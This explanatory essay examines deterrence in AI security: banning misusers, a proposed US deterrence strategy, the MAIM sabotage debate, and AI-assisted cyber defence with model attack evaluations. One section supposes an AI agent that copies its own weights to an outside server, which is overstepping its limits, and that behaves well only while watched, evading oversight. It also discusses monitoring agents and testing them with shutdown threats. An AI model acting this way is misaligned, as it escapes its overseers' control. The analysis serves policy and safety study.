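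Anonymous users are hard to apprehend even when a developer spots them. Many attackers in the 2026 cases used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account, so the misuse appeared to come from the customer. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. Identity checks have a similar weakness. One group sent victims to a fake website that passed them through a genuine identity check, and then took over the verified session.

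Even the certainty of a ban may not deter these users. Nagin's finding is about arrest, which can lead to a trial, a criminal record and prison. A thief with a supply of stolen API keys loses very little when a developer blocks one.

Deterrence weakens with experience. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's observation that experienced offenders think punishment less likely than novices do, and that people worry less about capture after avoiding it. An AI user who returns after every ban learns that bans are easy to get around. The effect of publicity can also fade. Tyler describes a well-publicised crackdown on drunk driving that worked until drivers realised how rarely the police caught anyone. Bans probably best deter casual users who have a real name and credit card on the account.

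Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Tyler notes that income is hard to hide when tax is withheld from it, but not in a cash economy. Similarly, a developer can see the requests made to a model on its own computers, but no company sees those made to a privately run open-weight model, so investigators may have nothing to detect until an attack reaches a victim. The certainty principle therefore predicts weak deterrence here, although the police can still punish the attack if they can find who made it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors.

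The criminological research is least useful for state agencies. It mostly studies individuals who choose whether to break a rule and fear the consequences for themselves, whereas an intelligence officer follows orders and has a government's protection. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States generally identifies who carried out major cyber operations but finds it harder to offer convincing public proof. Attribution may also become less reliable, since Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a state is responsible. Even a correct attribution rarely leads to an arrest. For a state, the nearest equivalent to being caught is being accused, provided that accusations regularly bring consequences.

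### The proposal for a national AI deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues want the US government to decide in advance how it would respond if another state attacked American AI, for example by stealing model weights, sabotaging infrastructure or coercing staff. Their proposal is not aimed at ordinary misuse, but theft can make misuse much easier, because a state with stolen weights could run the model without the developer watching.

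The strategy would combine a detailed, largely classified policy to guide government agencies with a shorter, vaguer public statement warning adversaries of consequences such as sanctions. Researchers would first work out proportionate responses, review the government's legal powers and study how adversaries would react. Officials would then have to agree on a policy across several departments, and no office currently has that job. According to the proposal, the strategy could make deterrence more credible without any new technical capability.

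The proposal came from a workshop with 14 experts from industry, government and civil society. It received the highest score for importance, 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies, at 46.75.

This narrow lead depends on how the researchers converted the scores. Experts rated each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers changed these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. We can infer the original ratings from the converted scores. The deterrence strategy's score is consistent with nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average 4.0. The same method gives an average of about 4.3 for intelligence sharing, which would put it ahead.

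The experts also disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about the average idea. The strategy scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, a measure that accounts for the effort required and the number of existing projects. The top idea on that measure, a hub for security guidance, scored 2.29.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with the strategy:

- A firm public commitment is easier to believe, but it can trap the government into a response that it would rather avoid.
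- Retaliation can escalate.
- The accused state may deny responsibility, and the government may be unable to publish its evidence.
- Naming AI systems as strategic assets may advertise their value and vulnerability.

The certainty principle suggests a further objection. Foreign intelligence services already target American AI. If the government threatened consequences for theft and then let several thefts pass, those services would learn to ignore the threat, as drivers learned to ignore the crackdown.

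Gekker and colleagues answer part of this by aiming to change adversaries' calculations enough to make attacks rarer and less severe, rather than to stop them all. They add that, without a declared policy, the United States may fail to discourage an attack but still retaliate and suffer the consequences of escalation. This is a reasonable argument for a strategy, but only if the government follows through. Modest penalties that it imposes regularly would probably deter more than severe ones that it rarely uses.

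### AI agents that act without authorization

An AI agent may do something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as copying its own weights to an outside server. The threat of liability can still deter the developer, and Tyler finds that deterrence works better for economically motivated crimes than for expressive or impulsive ones. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a firm worth $1 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

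It is less clear what it would mean to deter the agent itself. Fining the developer affects the agent only if the developer then alters or restricts it. The developer could penalise unauthorised actions during training, which might make them rarer. But training changes what the agent tends to do whether or not the agent expects a penalty, so it can work without the threat that deterrence depends on.

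An agent that drops an unauthorized action because it expects to be shut down comes closer to being deterred. The threat has worked in Snyder's sense, whether or not the agent feels anything like fear. But the agent might take the action when it thinks nobody is watching, so its good behaviour under observation would be weak evidence of how it behaves when unobserved.

Researchers could test whether an AI agent responds to the threat of shutdown by giving it the same task and the same prohibition many times while varying the stated chance that its operators will catch it and shut it down. If it broke the rule less often when that chance was higher, that would be evidence that the threat deters it. The prohibition has to stay the same throughout, because otherwise the agent might comply only because the warning told it that the action was forbidden.

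Tyler notes that imprisoning a drug dealer often just makes room for another. Similarly, shutting down one copy of an AI agent as punishment does not stop the other copies. It could deter them only if they learned about it, and copies with the same weights do not automatically share memories.

Gekker and colleagues mostly treat agents as systems to restrict. They recommend narrow permissions, detailed logs and live monitoring that can withdraw an agent's access. They also recommend research into ways to prove that an agent cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself out of a secure system. A developer can use these measures without knowing whether the agent responds to threats.

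## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage it. This idea is central to the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the bid before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying.

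The threat is meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disarm nuclear powers. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. The state might also lose control of what it built, which would endanger everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not the state can control the result.

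The threatened sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The version for general readers, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. To maintain the arrangement in either case, states would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, watch each other's progress, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

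MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other criminals, whom threats often fail to deter. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises competitiveness as making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. This goal is in tension with MAIM, because a government that follows the whole strategy tries to stay ahead of its rivals while warning them not to get too far ahead. Those rivals may not see much difference between keeping a lead and seeking a monopoly.

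For the threat to deter, five things have to be true:

1. A rival's lead in AI would threaten the survival of other states.
2. Those states can see the project in time.
3. They can stop it at a cost they are willing to bear.
4. The rival believes that they would.
5. The rival does better by holding back than by racing.

Critics have attacked all five. Six months after the proposal, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to many of those critics.

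### How much a lead would matter

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three beliefs about advanced AI. In the "dominance doctrine", the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. In the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence. In the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many human tasks but gives no state a weapon that beats all others. Under the dominance doctrine, states would have reason to sabotage a rival's project to avoid being overpowered. They would also have reason to do so under the extinction doctrine, because a system that nobody controls threatens them too. Under the replacement doctrine, they would be risking a war to stop something they could live with.

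The political scientist James Fearon gives the most careful argument that a rival's lead in AI would not be fatal. His paper is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most important tasks at least as well as people, could give a state high confidence in destroying all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once. The opponent can hide submarines, move launchers around, use decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the real strike. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in or releasing an underwater drone near a port. So even a state with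 far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize how quickly a state with superintelligence could invent and field new weapons, more than any particular weapon. They also respond to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. As Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the AI companies planning for a recursion are wrong.

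This reply leaves open whether Fearon is right about submarines, but predicting how governments will behave does not require settling that. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another paper in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expects a rival to disarm it has the same motive for sabotage as one that is right. Governments may therefore resort to sabotage because they believe the first premise, even if that premise is too weak to justify it.

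### Seeing the project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the case for MAIM but doubts that states can watch each other's AI projects well enough for it to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but are much less likely to notice a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American ones. Arnold adds that there are many laboratories to watch in many places, that progress may come in bursts, and that spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

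A state could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. American spies might also miss a real bid because it used few chips. Even a good spy agency would raise many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose that ten of a hundred large AI projects are real bids, and that the agency flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. It would flag nine of each, so half of its alarms would be false.

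Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. This only partly answers the objection, because under MAIM governments would act on what they believe a rival is doing. Their stronger argument is that governments can escalate in steps, since a cyberattack on a harmless project is a smaller mistake than a missile strike on one. Inspections could also reduce the number of mistakes.

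A state that threatens sabotage must also decide what its spies should look for. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that deterrence depends on a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt before it is too late. He has also argued that a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years, and they propose the recursion itself as a red line. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), considers even this line fuzzy. A laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually, without clearly crossing the line on any single day.

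Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a precise line is necessary. Their example is that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is limited evidence that a vague threat works, because perhaps nobody wanted to attack the grid or was able to. A blackout is also obvious to everyone on the day it happens, whereas even some of a laboratory's staff may not notice that its work has been automated.

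### Stopping it at an acceptable cost

The argument that sabotage is feasible depends on how AI companies work now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather spend on its models.

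Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, are much less convinced. As Mazarr restates their objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about which targets need to be hit. Crippling a whole national AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but if the dangerous project runs in a few enormous data centres, a saboteur needs to reach only those. Delaney thinks computing power is currently concentrated enough for this.

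He also describes a form of sabotage that takes fewer resources. China might plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or just claim that it had. The United States could then hesitate to trust its own model with military work, even though it would have to use the model for that work to gain a decisive advantage.

The greater problem is that sabotage may get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. They expect AI projects to become better guarded as the stakes rise, and to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own flaws. If covert methods stopped working, a state could keep up the threat only with missiles.

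Hardening AI projects against sabotage would take away the milder forms of sabotage on which Hendrycks and Khoja rely. They advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. But data centres that a foreign government can sabotage are also easier for that government to steal from, and few companies or voters would want to leave them vulnerable on purpose. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is so large, and has so many duplicate parts, that it would be hard to make it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, even if the US government wanted to.

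### Making the threat believable

An attack on American or Chinese soil could lead to war between nuclear powers, and each government knows that the other fears this. As Delaney notes, China also has a history of issuing "final warnings" and then doing little, so Washington might mistake a real warning for a bluff.

A threat of sabotage is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Successful sabotage removes the danger, which retaliation cannot do, so a government that expects a rival to subjugate it has a selfish reason to carry out the attack. Mueller similarly argues that a government will want to carry out some threats of punishment anyway once the other side has acted.

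Sabotage is hard to time. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent an attack. Its rivals would have to act earlier, when they know less about how close it is. Waiting for better evidence that an attack is necessary would make the attack less likely to work. Rehman and colleagues fear that this would leave each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

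Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can show their resolve gradually, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time for talks. They also reject the objection that victims may not know who attacked them, arguing that a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

Each of these answers is reasonable, but they are hard to combine. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show the rival that it has crossed a line. For that, the rival has to know that someone sabotaged the project, and roughly who and why. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, they will fix the bug and start again. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project without its owner learning that it crossed a line, but if the sabotage is open enough to make that clear, the owner also knows whom to retaliate against.

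### What the rival gets for holding back

Rehman and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if everyone believes the threat. A state that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if it carried on and a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends heavily on what the state gets if it holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that racing takes resources worth 10, and that sabotage has an 80% chance of ending the project. Racing is then worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average. If holding back is worth nothing, the state races, and the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 90% to deter it. But if the state expects a settlement worth 30 when it holds back, any chance above 60% is enough. Rivals could also threaten damage beyond ending the project.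 If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, that extra damage would have to exceed 12.5 to deter a state that gets nothing for holding back.

A promise to limit one's own AI projects can matter as much as a threat to sabotage a rival's. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. If it attacked American data centres while racing ahead itself, the United States would have strong reason to fight back. Mueller cautions that promises, like threats, can lack credibility, because a state that has stopped its project cannot be sure that the others will keep their side of the bargain, especially if they could then take the lead.

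Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that MAIM is useful even if a state races on regardless. The state has to spend money on protection, it may choose less risky methods, and other states can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to behave like this in practice. But here they are defending sabotage as a way to delay and weaken a project, and if the threat has to be carried out to produce these benefits, deterrence has already failed.

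### MAIM as a description and as a goal

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that he thinks critics have confused. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats and acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people should try to get the two countries to advance slowly and safely together under the threat of sabotage.

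He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if it does. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

Delaney's 25% is a personal judgement, and it leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where the threat alone persuades Washington not to race. He counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so a threat that succeeded without any attacks would not count, although he does mention that the United States might hold back for this reason. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate of successful coercion by sabotage than of successful deterrence.

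Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States gets superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks it will take many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of war to gain that time. Someone who thinks it will be fairly easy, or who dreads a future shared with the Chinese government, may prefer that the United States race ahead.

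People who favour MAIM should want remote data centres with imperfect security, while people who favour an American race should want hardened ones and a firm promise to retaliate. Delaney thinks both groups should support research on verification, since it would make an agreement possible if either side came to want one.

Hendrycks and Khoja often reply that their critics are really complaining about races to superintelligence in general. If sabotage is coming anyway, it is unfair to blame MAIM for it. But someone who recommends MAIM still has to show that publicising the threat and keeping data centres vulnerable would make things safer.

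### Denial, compellence or preventive attack

MAD relied on retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM relies on preemption, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that this reverses MAD's logic. In his view, nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM is supposed to keep the peace through first strikes.

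How to classify a threat of sabotage depends on whether the project has started and on what the threatener asks for.

| Situation | What the threatener does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has not crossed the line | Warns that the project would fail | Deterrence by denial |
| The rival has not crossed the line | Warns of further harm, such as a wider war | Deterrence by punishment |
| The rival has crossed the line | Uses threats or limited sabotage to make it stop | Compellence |
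| The rival has crossed the line or soon will | Disables the project without waiting for an answer | Preventive attack |

MAIM is closest to deterrence by denial, since it works mainly by convincing a rival that a bid for dominance will fail. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja can argue that the threat does not depend on attributing the sabotage. But states usually practise denial on their own territory, for example by fortifying a border. Under MAIM, a state has to attack a rival's property, which risks a larger war.

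Whether the threat is deterrence or compellence also depends on where the line is. If the line is fully automated recursion, a state can still warn its rivals before they reach it. If it is the pursuit of superintelligence itself, a threat would be compellence, because several companies have already announced that they are pursuing it. Compellence is harder to comply with quietly, because a government that stops under threat has visibly given in, while one that never starts a project can say that it never wanted to. Delaney suggests that Washington could save face by attributing a slowdown to its own safety concerns.

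If the threat fails, the remaining option is a preventive attack, which Mueller loosely defines as weakening an adversary ahead of a possible conflict by armed force or related means, including cyberattacks. He distinguishes this from preemption, which means striking first when an adversary is about to attack. Preemptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A court would probably want to know how imminent the danger was, which is hard to observe.

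Like the Allied sabotage of heavy-water plants, successful sabotage of an AI project could limit the harm the project does even if the threat of sabotage deterred nobody. On Snyder's approach, an analyst would have to score MAIM separately for the projects it discourages and the projects it stops.

### Slowing a race without stopping it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as one of the promising alternatives to a race for AGI. It could delay the most advanced systems, giving researchers time to make AI safer and societies time to adapt. They take it most seriously for situations with substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

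They do not expect sabotage to halt progress for good. Saboteurs can damage a large data centre, but algorithms and chips go on improving elsewhere. As these gains accumulate and engineers learn to spread training over many sites, developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs less to attack.

They worry most about escalation. One state might wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work, and fire missiles at the centre. The threat also works only if the leaders on both sides share some beliefs, above all that crossing the line is dangerous enough to provoke an attack. A government that does not believe this will continue its project and be surprised by the attack.

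A long standoff might make AI itself more dangerous, because states would want systems that could prevail against a powerful adversary, and training for this could encourage AI to seek power. But states would build AI to favour themselves anyway, and the delay would help researchers who work on controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which effect is larger. They also cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and conclude that in most circumstances it is unclear whether states should pursue deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja endorse MAIM more strongly, calling it the best option available.

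### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. Under his Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt by dispersing and hardening data centres, protecting infrastructure, and training people to keep working when systems fail. It would keep the means to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike.

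*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach. It proposes that the United States prepare to ride out the transition to AGI, however it goes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. The goal is neither to win the race nor to slow it. Other RAND work suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding AI-caused disruption.

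Promises not to attack would be easy to make, but Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Resilience is more dependable because it does not require the other side's cooperation, and Mueller notes that it usually poses little threat to others. But it also makes the other side's sabotage less likely to work, and Mueller warns that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

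Which of these is better depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, uneven progress across fields, and long delays before discoveries become weapons. If he is right, a rival will never face a moment when it must attack or submit, and hardening data centres will simply make attacks less tempting. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, the same hardening could remove the last chance to stop one state from dominating the others. They also warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic.

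MAIM, like the RAND strategies, is a proposal by researchers. Mazarr judges that neither the American nor the Chinese government has so far thought in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese officials, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared and one side began to fear defeat.

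## Defending against attack with AI

The resilience that Mazarr recommends is only possible if defenders can protect their systems from attackers who also use AI. Most of the evidence comes from cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI to carry them out and defenders already use it to stop them.

To protect a hospital's records system, for example, its software suppliers look for flaws in their code and write fixes, which the hospital's staff have to install. If an intruder gets in anyway, somebody has to notice, perhaps because a receptionist's account has started copying thousands of files at night. Staff can limit the damage by disconnecting machines and cancelling stolen passwords. They recover by restoring the records from backups that the intruder could not reach.

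AI models already do some of the work of defending against attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. It found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account, according to a May 2026 update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But most of the public evidence is about finding flaws, and much less is about detecting attacks or recovering from them.

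### A model of a breach

Suppose a network has n unrepaired flaws, and an attacker finds and exploits each one with chance a, independently of the others. If a single flaw is enough to get in, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The table shows what happens when the defender repairs flaws and the attacker gets better at finding them.

| Flaws left (n) | Attacker's chance with each (a) | Chance of a breach |
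|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |

Repairing 90 of the 100 flaws cuts the risk of a break-in from 87% to 18%. If attackers then use AI to raise their chance of exploiting each flaw to 10%, the risk returns to 65%. The repairs were still worth making, since these attackers would almost certainly have broken into the original network. But to bring the risk back to roughly 18%, the defender has to repair eight of the remaining ten flaws, which may be the hardest to find.

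The risk depends mostly on n times a, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find, so a defender can also reduce a by making flaws harder to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Visitors could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code without logging in, even though the feature it belonged to was off by default. The developers have since closed off about a fifth of the code to such visitors. This protects against undiscovered flaws, because attackers cannot exploit flaws in code they cannot reach.

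An attacker often needs more than one flaw to succeed. A browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the program, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to escape from it. If each layer has a 65% chance of failing, and the two fail independently, the attacker gets through both about 42% of the time.

A breach also does less harm if the defender responds quickly. Suppose an undetected intruder does damage worth 100, while one caught early does damage worth 10. If the defender catches 80% of intruders early, the average breach costs 28. With a 65% chance of a breach, the expected loss is about 18, the same as if the defender caught nobody but cut the chance of a breach to 18%. A defender who cannot find the last few flaws may do better to spend the money on monitoring.

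### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other. In some kinds of conflict, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if two armies on a long border are small, the defender leaves gaps that an invader can slip through, but if both are large, the defender can cover the whole line. AI may therefore favour attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another.

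They applied the same idea to the search for software flaws, which a small change to the breach model illustrates. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search independently and equally hard, so each finds the same share s of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. A flaw is then dangerous only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability s(1 − s).

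| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders do little searching for software flaws, attackers rarely find any. As the searches improve, attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, and the risk rises. Once the searches are nearly complete, defenders have removed almost every flaw, and the risk falls. If this is right, better AI could make software less safe for some years and then much safer than it is now.

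That outcome requires the defender to repair flaws as well as find them. If the defender finds 99.9% of the flaws but repairs only 90% of those in time, about ten remain. An attacker who is equally good at searching will find nearly all of them, so a breach is practically certain. New code can add more flaws, and Gekker and colleagues warn that AI can speed up the release of vulnerable software. However, the two sides' searches may not be independent. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can repair the ones the attacker would have found.

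### How well AI models attack networks

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how much of an attack a model can carry out on its own. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. (AISI had first given GPT-5.5 a score of 2 in 10, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models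 in UK cyber evaluation* reported.)

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could partly be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported in the summer that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models had finished it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

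These tests show that AI models can carry out a long attack without human guidance on a small, poorly defended network, but not whether they could do so on a well-defended one. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, and the range was built around a route to full control. Nobody was watching for intruders, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm.

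The missing defenders could make a large difference. If a security team had only a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, it would miss about 19% of complete attacks. The team would still have to react in time, which is harder when software is carrying out the attack. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response, but by late October it had listed no results from one on its blog.

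Tests by the security company Irregular come closer to real conditions because they use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular concludes that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

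OpenAI's own results, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), are more worrying. In an assessment led by experts, Astra broke into a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The results may differ because the two companies meant different things by "hardened", or because the experts got better performance from the model. In either case, breaking into one hardened program is different from moving through a network while a security team defends it.

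Irregular's results also contain some good news for that team. In a set of 22 smaller challenges, Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was barely better at evading detection (52% compared with 51%). That comparison uses only a handful of tasks, but if the pattern holds more widely, detection will stay useful for longer than defences that rely on attackers not finding flaws.

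### Giving defenders access first

Defensive acceleration means investing heavily in technologies that help defenders, so they can stay ahead of attackers without anyone having to stop AI development. Barnett and Scher trace the idea to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In cybersecurity, companies have applied it by giving defenders a new AI model before everyone else. In the breach model's terms, they hope to reduce n before attackers can raise a.

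Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, on condition that they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

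In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and is open to organisations, established researchers and open-source maintainers. The second also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

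OpenAI followed a similar order with Astra in September. It gave a small group of testers Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version with stronger safeguards, which OpenAI expected to obstruct some legitimate security work at first. OpenAI said it was reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during testing, but did not say in its announcement how many flaws Daybreak users had found or repaired.

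The order of access matters only if it gives defenders enough time. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and could already finish The Last Ones occasionally. But it failed to turn any of 41 known browser flaws into attacks that ran the attacker's own code, while the best models succeeded with about 20. Defenders therefore have a longer head start against some attacks than others.

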